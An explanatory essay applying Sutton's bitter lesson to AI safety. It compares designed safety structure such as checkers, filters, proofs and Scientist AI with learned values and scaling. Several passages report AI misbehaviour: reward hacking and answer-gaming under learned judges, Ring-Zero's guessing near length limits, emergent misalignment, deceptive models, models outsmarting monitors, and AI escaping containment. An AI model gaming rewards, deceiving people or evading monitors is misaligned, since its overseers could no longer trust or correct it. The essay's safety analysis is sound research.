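# The Bitter Lesson and AI Safety: Structure That Uses Computation and Structure That Encodes Human Knowledge

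## What the bitter lesson says about search, learning and built-in knowledge

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that use growing computing power have in the long run beaten methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a problem. Richard Sutton made the claim in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and he received the 2024 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He is still working on the essay's programme. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton had set out to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts of power.

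The essay matters to AI safety, though it does not mention it, because several plans for making AI safe depend on parts that people design, such as rules, checks and limits. A reader of Sutton may suspect that growing computation displaces such parts.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training is the process of adjusting those numbers. For example, a phone that finds every photograph of the family cat probably uses a neural network. During training, software ran labelled pictures through the network and adjusted the numbers slightly after each mistake until mistakes became rare, without anyone writing down what the cat looks like. A large language model is a neural network trained the same way on text to predict the next word.

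### Four observations and the cases behind them

Sutton draws four observations from about seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher. In the long run, the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. A breakthrough then comes from the opposite approach, scaling up search and learning. The lesson is bitter because researchers were fond of the approach that lost.

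Sutton's first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game's special structure. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead relied on deep search, using purpose-built hardware to examine enormous numbers of possible continuations. According to Sutton, the researchers who had relied on human knowledge took this badly. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy, and that people don't play chess that way.

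Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers put great effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge of the game and its special features. This effort proved irrelevant or worse once others found out how to search effectively at scale. Learning also played a much larger part than it had in 1997. Programs played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how good a position is for a player. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, Sutton traced this back to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro had trained by reinforcement learning decades earlier. He described AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, as in some sense a scaled-up version of that process with a new way of searching.

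In the 1970s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes (the units of sound that distinguish one word from another) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat the sound as evidence about a hidden sequence of states and use probabilities estimated from recordings. The statistical entrants did far more computation and won. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later relied on even less human knowledge and used more data and computation.

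Computer vision gets only a few lines in the essay. Early methods looked for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for hand-designed local features of an image. Modern networks discard all this and keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector at every position in the picture, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image should make no difference. (Those assumptions are still a designer's choice, a point to which critics of the essay return.)

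The four cases show that hand-built systems stalled, but they don't fully explain why. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) offers a reason from the study of language, and its explanation is more credible because its own system is built from grammar rules and logic, the kind of approach that lost. For decades linguists had formal ways of writing down the meaning of sentences that allowed inference and consistency checks. These representations worked, but there weren't enough labeled sentences. Projects such as FrameNet and PropBank needed people to mark up sentences by hand, which was slow, expensive and inconsistent. The stock of knowledge therefore grew in proportion to human effort, while computation grew exponentially.

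The essay's four cases are limited evidence, since it does not count the problems on which hand-built knowledge remained competitive. Sutton was also not a neutral observer; he told Patel that he had always been rooting for the simple principles. In the same conversation, he called the lesson an empirical observation about one period of history, which need not apply to the next seventy years. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (Rogers, 2026) separates a "hard" reading, on which scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, on which methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. The four observations support the soft reading, while the hard one draws on the essay's more sweeping sentences, such as the claim that only the use of computation matters in the long run.

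### The falling cost of computation

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. He sees Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, as one instance of this trend. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if their computing power will stay fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be nearly the only way to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others.

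Recent figures support Sutton on the trend but suggest a more complicated cause. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, which means it doubles every 1.7 years. The growth was uneven, and Epoch AI explains that performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers shifted to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's GB300 costs about five and a half times what its P100 cost in 2016, after inflation, but delivers about 200 times the performance.

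The computation used to train the leading language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper chips account for some of that growth, but most of it comes from developers spending more to run more chips for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training costs have grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Sutton's argument works with either source of growth, but no budget can more than triple every year for decades.

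Suppose a piece of hand-built knowledge improves a system as much as a tenfold increase in computation would. With training computation growing fivefold a year, a rival that simply uses more computation would catch up in roughly 17 months. If budgets stayed flat and only chips improved, catching up would take nearly six years, which is a long time for an engineer with a product to ship. How soon the lesson applies therefore depends heavily on how fast developers increase their spending.

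Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, some six times faster than the price of computation. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Cheaper hardware, better methods and competition between sellers all contribute to that fall, so it does not measure the trend that Sutton's argument relies on.

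### Why search and learning

Search here means generating many candidate moves, plans or answers and keeping those that score best. A navigation app searches when it compares possible routes and shows the quickest. Tree search looks ahead through branching sequences, as a chess player does when thinking "if I go there, she goes here, and then I have two choices". Learning means improving from data or experience.

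Sutton names search and learning because both can use all the computation available. With twice the computing power, a search can examine twice as many candidates, and a learning program can play twice as many practice games or train a bigger network on more data. A program that relies on a list of chess maxims will only consult the same maxims sooner on a faster machine. Sutton recalled to Patel that researchers once called search and learning "weak methods" because they used only general principles, and reserved the word "strong" for systems filled with human knowledge, but he thinks the weak methods have won.

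Search and learning also help each other, and *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) quantifies how much learning speeds up search when a reliable test can recognise a correct solution. On such problems, a search that tries every possibility will eventually find a solution without any learning. Learning raises the probability that the system gives to the right answer, so the search reaches it earlier. If learning shortens the description of the solution by Δ bits, the search finds it 2^Δ times faster. For example, someone can open a bicycle lock with a thousand combinations by trying them all. A hint that rules out half the combinations provides one bit and halves the work, while ten bits of hints would cut the work about a thousandfold, enough to open the lock at the first try. On hard problems, trying every possibility would take far too long, so search without learning achieves little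 in practice.

Search can also continue after training. Test-time computation is the computation a finished system uses while someone is using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how "reasoning" systems generate and compare several answers in a written chain of thought before replying. It reports that one such model, s1, did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more computation per answer. The numbers adjusted during training stay fixed throughout. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes a parallel form of test-time computation, in which the system writes many complete answers independently and picks one, from a sequential form, in which it builds an answer through several steps of search.

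Either way, something has to do the picking. Sometimes a checker can do it: a program that decides by fixed rules whether a candidate meets a stated condition. Checking a finished sudoku is the everyday case, since a few lines of code can confirm that every row, column and box contains each digit once, however the solver arrived at the grid. (The research literature often says "verifier", and uses the word for other things as well.)

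For most questions, no such rules exist. Nobody can write a short program that decides whether a letter of condolence is kind, for example. Developers then use a learned judge, which is a model trained to score candidates. A reward model, which supplies the score in reinforcement learning, is a learned judge, and so is a language model that grades another model's answers. A learned judge can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of systems that become wordy because longer answers happen to earn higher scores. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) takes as its central question why selecting answers with such an imperfect judge helps at all.

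### What designers should build in

Sutton's second general point, which has had less attention than the first, is that the contents of minds are irredeemably complex. He argues that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. These are all part of the outside world, which is endlessly complex, so designers should build in only "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity for themselves. He wants agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". For example, an engineer would give a household robot a way to learn about cups by handling them, rather than a definition of a cup.

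Someone still has to design the meta-method. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, investors at Sequoia Capital asked Sutton in 2026 what people get wrong about the essay. He answered that it does not reject fancy algorithms, which are necessary but have to scale with computation. He objects to built-in human knowledge, and an elaborate algorithm may contain very little of it.

Sutton also concedes more to built-in knowledge than his reputation suggests. He writes in the essay that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", and he told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning ought to be friends. But he argues that they tend to conflict in practice, for three reasons. Time spent on one approach leaves researchers less time for the other, they become attached to the approach they have invested in, and hand-built knowledge tends to complicate a system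 in ways that make it harder for general methods to use more computation. The first two reasons are about researchers, and a sufficiently disciplined team could presumably avoid those problems. The third is about the systems themselves, and it matters most for anyone who wants to add designed parts to a powerful AI. Sutton asserts it in the essay without working through an example, and he admitted to Patel that he was speculating about why starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly.

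Large language models show that it can be hard to classify a real system as using computation or encoding human knowledge, because they use enormous amounts of computation to learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote. Speaking to Sequoia Capital, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they have scaled so far but he expects the finite supply of human text to hold them back. Many engineers who cite the essay in favour of scaling up language models would agree only that they are a positive example.

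### The question for designed safety structure

A specification is a precise statement of what a system or an output must satisfy, like an order to a carpenter for a shelf 80 centimetres wide that can bear 20 kilograms. A checker needs a specification to check against. A safety constraint is a limit on what an AI system may do or output. People can write it by hand, like a fixed limit of 100 kilometres an hour on a van's speed. A program can calculate it from the situation, like the gap a car needs to the vehicle in front at its current speed. A model can also learn it from examples, as a spam filter does.

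All of these are structure, in the sense of something that designers fix in advance in or around an AI system. Some proposals for safe AI depend heavily on structure, so it matters that the bitter lesson is not an argument against all of it. Sutton recommends search, and a search procedure is structure too. His argument suggests a distinction between structure that uses computation and structure that encodes knowledge. The first kind produces better results with more computing power, even if the human-written part stays the same. The second kind gets its value from what people wrote into it, and improves only when people write more or write better. Deep search in chess is an example of the first kind, and a book of chess maxims is an example of the second.

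Safety structure is harder to classify because it can encode human knowledge and still make use of more computation. People wrote the rules in a sudoku checker, and more computing power won't improve them. But the same code can check a million grids as well as one, so a faster search can make more use of the checker without anyone changing it.

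## The view that designed safety structure will be overtaken by scale

A reader persuaded by Sutton might reply that sudoku is an unusually easy case. Its rules are complete and fit on an index card, whereas nobody has a complete set of rules for what a capable AI must not do. On this view, safety designs will go the way of the chess maxims. Different people have defended different parts of the position, and at its strongest it runs as follows:

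1. A safety design encodes what its designers understand about an AI system and the harm it could do.
2. That understanding grows slowly, so the design soon stops getting much better.
3. General learning systems keep improving with computation and eventually do the same job better.
4. An AI that depends on the overtaken design falls behind its rivals, or its developer drops the design.

If all this is right, designed structure can protect people only from fairly weak AI, and the safety of stronger systems has to come from what they learn.

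### Evidence that safety designs fall behind

Research on interpretability, the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network, suggests that human understanding may reach its limit early. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that anyone could summarise an advanced model's behaviour in a paragraph, since the model's numbers fill terabytes. A summary that short would leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of neurons that seemed to handle one task in a 70-billion-parameter model, but the neurons did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott still support engineering, but they prefer to work with patterns of activity across many neurons, and they report using these to make models more honest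 and harder to attack.

General systems have already overtaken one kind of safety design, the filter that screens users' requests. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) compared specialised filters on the market with general language models that were asked whether a request was harmful. The specialised filters recognised known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, but often missed plainly harmful requests that used no trick. The general models did better overall. Many specialised filters are themselves trained models, so the result is evidence against narrow training as much as against hand-written rules. *BELLS-O*, a later benchmark, compares 28 systems on false alarms, speed and cost as well as detection, because a filter that detects harmful requests well may still be useless if it delays every message.

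Developers may also abandon a safety design that works. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, observe that most proposals for safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard way of training leading models. Developers normally train these models on a large amount of text, then on examples of good answers, then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dung and Mai's main example of a departure is Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals. Its long-term version would need training from scratch.

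Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers must give up to make a system safe. The larger the tax, the more developers will be tempted to skip the safety measures. For example, AI from 2010 could not cause a catastrophe, but nobody would accept a rule against building anything better. Even a provably safe system might go unused if it performed worse than its rivals.

They still see value in unusual designs, because these may fail under different conditions from the standard methods. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together.

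### Sutton's lesson applied to alignment

Alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want. According to an argument that has circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum as a "second bitter lesson", alignment researchers are repeating the chess programmers' mistake by hoping for clever techniques. On this view, developers will give AI agents more freedom because that makes them more useful, and the agents will then choose their own sub-goals. Once there are many such agents, those that copy themselves most successfully will spread, so natural selection, rather than careful design, will determine what AI systems aim for.

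Despite its name, the second lesson is a rather different claim from Sutton's. His lesson is about which methods solve problems best, not which agents will multiply. The second lesson also holds only if AI systems copy themselves without people choosing which copies to run. At present, developers and customers make most of those choices, and they can take safety into account.

*High-Compute Alignment & Control* presents a more practical version of this view. Noam Brown gave the talk on behalf of a fellow AI researcher, Stephen McAleer, and pointed out where he disagreed with the slides. McAleer argues that alignment techniques must improve with computation just as AI agents do. A little alignment training at the end won't be enough, since a model may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble that training. He also expects capable models to outsmart the smaller ones that monitor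 them. Brown was less sure, because monitoring is easier than acting.

McAleer's remedy is a contest in which one model tries to fool a grader by cheating, the grader learns to catch it, and the winner is determined by a known right answer. Developers would then use the trained grader throughout the training of other models. Brown warned that the grader might be reliable only where right answers are available. Even so, McAleer is arguing for a kind of designed structure, in which people design the contest and computation improves the grader.

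### The Ring-Zero experiment

The most direct recent evidence that scale can replace hand-built parts comes from mathematics. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained two language models by "zero RL", which applies reinforcement learning to a model that has only learned to predict text, without giving it human-written solutions to imitate. The models had 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

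Both models made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned one point for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. At first, fixed rules compared each answer with the known solution. When the problems became harder and a correct answer could take several forms, another language model made the comparison.

The larger model learned faster and scored higher. After 3,600 training steps it solved 89% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while the smaller one solved 72% after 5,200 steps. On the 2025 competition the scores were 83% and 64%.

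Tang and colleagues also report that their 104-billion-parameter model set out its work in a structured way and checked it only after they added a hand-designed reward, while the 1-trillion-parameter model learned to do both without that reward. The larger model's only formatting instruction was to reason step by step, but it also numbered its steps and tried alternative methods. When it calculated the volume of liquid in a tank lying on its side, for instance, it compared its result with a standard formula and then rechecked its integration. Tang and colleagues conclude that such hand-crafted aids become "completely redundant" at this scale, and present the result as confirming the bitter lesson.

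The result is in the direction Sutton would predict, but its strength is hard to judge. Tang and colleagues state that the extra reward was unnecessary but give no controlled comparison. They tested individual design choices only on the smaller model, to save computation.

Scale made one set of reasoning aids unnecessary, but training the model still required the rest of the designed structure. In one of those tests, a loose rule about tags let the model add endless garbled text after its answer, so the researchers adopted a stricter rule that gave credit only if the model stopped properly, and they kept it for every stage of training. In another, training collapsed when they removed a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

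A larger obstacle to drawing conclusions about safety is that many safety constraints work against the reward. Checking one's work, by contrast, leads to more correct answers, which earned reward, so training pushed a sufficiently capable model towards doing it. A delivery robot rewarded for speed may well discover shortcuts, but nothing in that reward would teach it to slow down near a school.

The larger model also learned an unwanted behavior, which Tang and colleagues call "context anxiety". As it neared its own estimate of its length limit, it stopped reasoning and guessed, because an unfinished answer earned no reward and a guess might be right. When asked to count the triangles in a grid with one diagonal, it described the counting as complex and gave 20 as an educated guess.

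*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested models of 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on a safety task that involved answering questions about images. A reward based only on outcomes moved the models in the wrong direction at every size. The paper's improvement score rose with scale, from −0.98 to −0.64, but stayed below zero. A redesigned reward produced positive scores at every size, but they did not rise steadily with scale. From the smallest model to the largest, they were +0.21, +0.48, +0.01 and +0.22. Someone persuaded by Ring-Zero could answer that 32 billion parameters is too few, since a model three times as large still needed help in that work. That is possible, but showing it would take an experiment on a much larger model.

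Whether scale helps also seems to depend on the safety property. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a 2024 post, summarises a comparison of dozens of open language models, in which scores on about half the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. For example, more capable models tended to be more truthful. Bias was less closely related to ability, and more capable models tended to be more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. The post advises researchers to focus on problems that scale does not solve. It also warns that these relationships can change, since truthfulness was less closely tied to ability in weaker models.

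### Dalrymple's case for learned values

People who expect designed limits to fail generally want models to acquire good values and judgment in training, much as an employer might hire a trustworthy bookkeeper instead of writing a rule for every invoice. David Dalrymple (davidad) supports this approach, even though he was the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), the main proposal for AI with formal safety guarantees, and ran the UK's Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's funder, ARIA (2025), widened its scope from the control of physical systems to mathematical assurance in general.

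He explained his change of mind in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. His earlier plan assumed that governments would make every developer with enough computing power use AI safely. He no longer believes they will, partly because China is reportedly trying to end its dependence on foreign chip-making equipment, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to sustain. He also thinks the formal tools will arrive too late. In 2022 he expected them to take five to ten years, and he now says they would already need to be ready.

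Dalrymple still considers the formal approach technically feasible. He thinks engineers could build a container that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could not escape for another 20 or 30 years. They would give the AI only problems with a single correct answer, so that it could not hide anything harmful in its choice of solution. He estimates that such tasks generate 5% to 12% of GDP. That would be very useful, but developers who accepted the limit would give up most of what AI could earn, which is an extreme form of Dung and Mai's safety tax.

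His technical reasons concern how models learn values. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, had learned without human games and beaten its predecessor. He concluded that great ability could develop without human values, and so he turned towards containment. Language models changed his mind again. He had questioned each new one to see whether it was becoming wise, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were the first he found encouraging.

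He explains this with research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code also led it to praise Hitler. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training on one virtue should strengthen others. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a dialogue from January 2026, describes his growing hope that some models are already aligned enough to improve themselves in a good direction.

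He objects to verifier rewards for the same reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model earns reward when its output passes a test. Some ways of passing involve deception, so training can make the model more deceptive, and if its values are entangled, the rest of its conduct gets worse too. He believes this happened to OpenAI's o3, which he calls "a pathological liar". He would instead have the model compare its own attempts, considering both the test results and which attempt was wiser, and then train it on those judgments. He makes a partial exception for proofs checked in Lean, though he expects stronger systems to find ways around Lean too.

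Dalrymple's advice fits poorly with Ring-Zero, whose models learned from the kind of reward he wants laboratories to abandon. It also depends on the model already having fairly good judgment, because a model with bad values would presumably approve of bad conduct. Dalrymple acknowledges that he can share little of his evidence. He told The Cognitive Revolution that it comes from his own conversations with models, and that listeners should not be fully persuaded by his conviction.

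He still sees a use for formal tools, and wants well-behaved AI systems to use them to prove things to one another and to build secure software. So he supports learned values but rejects the idea that developers should simply abandon designed structure.

### From encoded knowledge to all designed structure

The weakest step in the argument is extending Sutton's lesson from designs that encode human knowledge to all designed structure. Sutton does not extend it that far, since people have to design search and learning too. The transformer, the network design behind large language models, is another human invention that fits the lesson. According to the textbook of CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the transformer contains no specific knowledge of language and becomes more powerful with more computation and data.

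Some safety structure encodes human knowledge, but not knowledge of how the AI thinks. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) accepts that people cannot explain the most useful abilities of language models, but draws the opposite conclusion to the scaling view. It argues that if a strong model can appear aligned without being so, developers should rely on permission controls, which limit what the model can reach regardless of what is going on inside it. Designers still need to understand the controls themselves, however, and a sufficiently capable AI might find a flaw they had missed.

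The argument is much stronger against a fixed list of forbidden phrases, which improves only when someone adds to it. But a developer can replace the list with a general model that judges each request, and keep the designed step that blocks any request judged harmful. That step is useful because *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* found that leading models often answered requests they had recognised as harmful. The blocking step may be only a few lines of code, and it blocks more harmful requests whenever the model gets better at recognising them.

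## The view that search and checking are exempt and safety can be built from them

The opposite view also starts from Sutton, who counts search among the methods that win in the long run. Search needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. On this view, both search and checking are exempt from the bitter lesson, so a safety method that consists of them should improve as computation grows.

### Sutton on verification and discovery

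Sutton treated checking as central to AI long before he wrote his essay. In a short note from November 2001, he proposed a Verification Principle: an AI system can create and maintain knowledge only as far as it can verify that knowledge itself. Where it can't, people have to find and correct its mistakes, so the system can't grow beyond what they can monitor. For example, a hand-built database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but it can't check whether they do.

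Deep Blue satisfied the principle when it chose moves. It rated a move highly because its search had found that the move led to a good position, so nobody had to write down which moves to prefer. But it could not search to the end of a game, so it used a formula that people had tuned by hand to score the positions where its search stopped. It had no way to test that formula. Sutton thought TD-Gammon was better in this respect because it assessed and improved its own scoring.

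He also pointed out that planning programs nearly always rely on people to specify what each action will do. That is easy in chess, where a bishop's move has one known result, but much harder for a task like taking a bagel to a colleague's office, since the colleague may be out.

The principle supports search, but it sets a higher standard than most safety proposals meet. A program can test its answers with a human-written checker, but it usually can't test whether the checker tests for the right condition, just as Deep Blue could not test its own scoring formula.

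In his 2026 talk *AI Creativity and Discovery*, Sutton applies the idea to current systems. He describes discovery as trying many things (variation), finding out which work (evaluation) and keeping the best (selective retention). Evolution, science and reinforcement learning all work this way. Generative AI that has only learned to resemble its training examples can produce variety, because its output is partly random, but it can't evaluate that output as it runs, so it loses any good new idea it happens to produce.

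A person may do the evaluation, as when a user asks for ten pictures and keeps one. Sutton cares more about evaluation by a clear objective, such as checkmate, because only that lets the process run without people. The Decoder's report on the talk, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, gives a formally valid proof as another such objective. Sutton includes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs for a program to check, among the systems capable of true discovery. He doesn't expect the variation to be completely blind, since a good scientist doesn't pick theories at random. Learned knowledge can still guide what a system tries.

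Sutton does not present any of this as a route to safety. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI* (2026), he opposes centralised control based on "fear/safety". It is other people who argue that safety can be built from search and checking.

### Finding an answer and checking it

That version relies on the fact that checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone looking for them by trying the primes in order, starting with 2, 3 and 5, will find on the 23rd division that 83 goes in exactly 97 times. Checking that 83 times 97 is 8,051 takes only one multiplication.

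The gap grows quickly as the primes get larger. For a product of two ten-digit primes, the same method could take more than 400 million divisions, while the check is still one multiplication that a person could do on paper. Faster factoring methods exist, but for large numbers they also take far more work than the check.

The check works equally well whoever found the factors, so people could use answers from an AI they don't trust. This makes the asymmetry attractive for safety. People do have to ask the right question, though, because a checker that only multiplied would also accept 1 and 8,051.

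A fixed checker also turns extra computation into more answers that people can rely on, even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 1% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 99.3% for 500. Most of the 500 answers will be wrong, but the checker lets the developer discard those and keep any correct one.

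Search is much less reliable if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose the model is right once in a hundred attempts and the checker accepts one in every hundred wrong answers. About half of the accepted answers will then be wrong, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem, where the model is right once in a thousand attempts, about nine in ten will be wrong. More computation produces more accepted answers but doesn't make them more reliable, because their reliability depends on the checker and on how often the model is right.

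Many safety questions are also about every possible input. A bank wants to know that no input will make its software leak customers' details, and a long list of harmless inputs can't establish that. The searcher therefore has to supply a proof as well as a program. Dalrymple told ARIA that such proofs make cheating harder when AI companies use the result as a training signal. A model can pass 20 tests of a sorting program by memorising the 20 answers, but a proof has to cover every possible list. A proof assistant's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can be small enough for people to inspect closely.

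### Safety methods that improve with computation

*The Sweet Lesson*, an online post, turns this view into a requirement that solutions to AI safety scale with computation. Its examples go well beyond exact checkers. In deliberative alignment, a model reasons about written safety rules before it answers, and more computation lets it reason for longer. In AI control, one team tries to make an AI's harmful plan succeed while another tries to stop it, and a longer contest gives a more reliable estimate of the danger. The post also includes debate between AIs and interpretability tools that explain the most important parts of a network first.

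A method that gets better with computation may still be approaching something nobody wants. The post therefore asks whether each method's ideal limit, meaning what it would produce with as much computation and data as it could use, is safe. For deliberative alignment, the question is whether a perfectly trained model would follow the rules themselves or only shortcuts that usually give the same answers. The post borrows a division of labour from a talk by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which researchers use theory to study the limits and experiments to check whether real systems meet the theory's conditions.

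Without its condition on limits, *The Sweet Lesson* would admit nearly any training method, as one reader's comment shows. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also improves with computation, the reader wrote, but if a model trains for long enough against a learned judge, the judge's score keeps rising while the real quality falls. Another reader asked what was new, since "scalable oversight" was already an established research field. A reply explained that this field aims to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and that its methods often benefit from computation, though no one had made that a requirement.

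### Scientist AI and its convergence claim

Bengio's Scientist AI is the post's most ambitious example, because its designers have tried to state the limit exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design that combines a world model, which generates theories that explain the available observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question.

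The system weighs theories by Bayes' rule, giving each a weight proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it gave to the observations. The prior favours short theories, so every ten extra bits needed to state a theory reduce its starting weight by a factor of about a thousand. The system then averages over theories instead of picking one. If two equally good theories disagree about whether a new chemical process will explode, the risk estimate should reflect both. A developer can use the system as a guardrail that blocks any action whose estimated risk is too high.

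A theory can be short and still take a lot of computation to apply. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Once the system has good theories, it can use them to generate its own practice questions, so the supply of real data no longer limits the training of the inference machine. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct probability given the theories and the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concludes that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers", and contrasts this with language models, which it says tend to become more deceptive.

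It also concedes that computation will always be finite, so the system may never come across a good theory. The paper compares the search to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Its partial remedy is to give the system all existing scientific theories as hypotheses. For smaller errors, it proposes confidence intervals and a more cautious guardrail, but a confidence interval can't easily allow for a theory the system has never considered.

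In a newer paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to address safety before the limit. They propose labeling most training text as claims that someone made, so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. They would also never have training reward the system for the consequences of its predictions. For example, a weather forecaster under this rule would get no reward for persuading people to carry umbrellas.

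They call a predictor "dangerous" if it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Their theorem limits the probability of having a dangerous predictor to at most C × R at every step of training. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

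The proof takes only a few lines, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues expect C to be small because training never rewards harmful consequences, and R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss the danger in 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all.

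They acknowledge that the theorem does not assume independence, and the argument looks most vulnerable here. A single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, could cause all 10,000 errors. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but experiments alone could not establish that it is right. The paper reports no experiments.

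The accuracy claim relies on convergence in the limit, which guarantees very little about accuracy at any particular computing budget. For example, a method whose error is 1 divided by the number of digits in its budget converges to the right answer, but reducing its error from 10% to 5% means going from a ten-digit budget to a twenty-digit one, which is about ten billion times as much computation. Bengio and colleagues do not give a convergence rate for their system, and they note that its error need not fall steadily as computation increases.

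The theorem answers only part of this objection. It applies at every training step, but it does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, such as a chemical plant's guardrail missing a dangerous reaction it has not learned to recognise. Bengio and colleagues would handle such cases with safety margins and by having the system decline to answer, but declining helps only if the system can detect its own uncertainty. The factoring check, by contrast, is exactly right from its first use.

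*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true within the design, but training such a system from scratch would still carry the safety tax that Dung and Mai describe.

### The Safeguarded AI programme's change of course

In November 2025 the UK's Safeguarded AI programme cancelled its plan to pay for a dedicated machine-learning team, which would have developed AI that could use the programme's mathematical tools. Dalrymple told ARIA that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He said many of the abilities he had meant to pay for now seemed likely to appear "by default", without the programme's help, and that he would probably not have selected any team.

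Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that £18 million moved from this work to tools for modelling and proof. Ammann shares Dalrymple's doubt about timely international agreement, in this case on a "gatekeeper" that would verify what powerful AI does. The programme therefore focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

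The new plan leaves the search to AI. Ammann suggests neural certificates for systems too complicated for an ordinary proof, such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. A certificate is a compact mathematical object whose existence guarantees some property, and checking one takes far less computation than finding one.

A heating controller that halves the gap between the actual temperature and the target every minute has a simple certificate. Simulating the controller from one starting temperature tests only that temperature. But if the gap is x, a minute later it is x/2, and its square has fallen from x² to x²/4. This holds for every x, so the room approaches the target from every starting temperature. The function x² is a Lyapunov function, the standard example of a certificate. Nobody could write such a function by hand for a power grid, but an AI might learn one. In Ammann's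 words, AI does the hard work "while the checker stays small and trusted".

The approach has some precedent. Under an earlier DARPA programme, software with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has historically risen steeply with the size of the system, an obstacle Ammann hopes AI will remove. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

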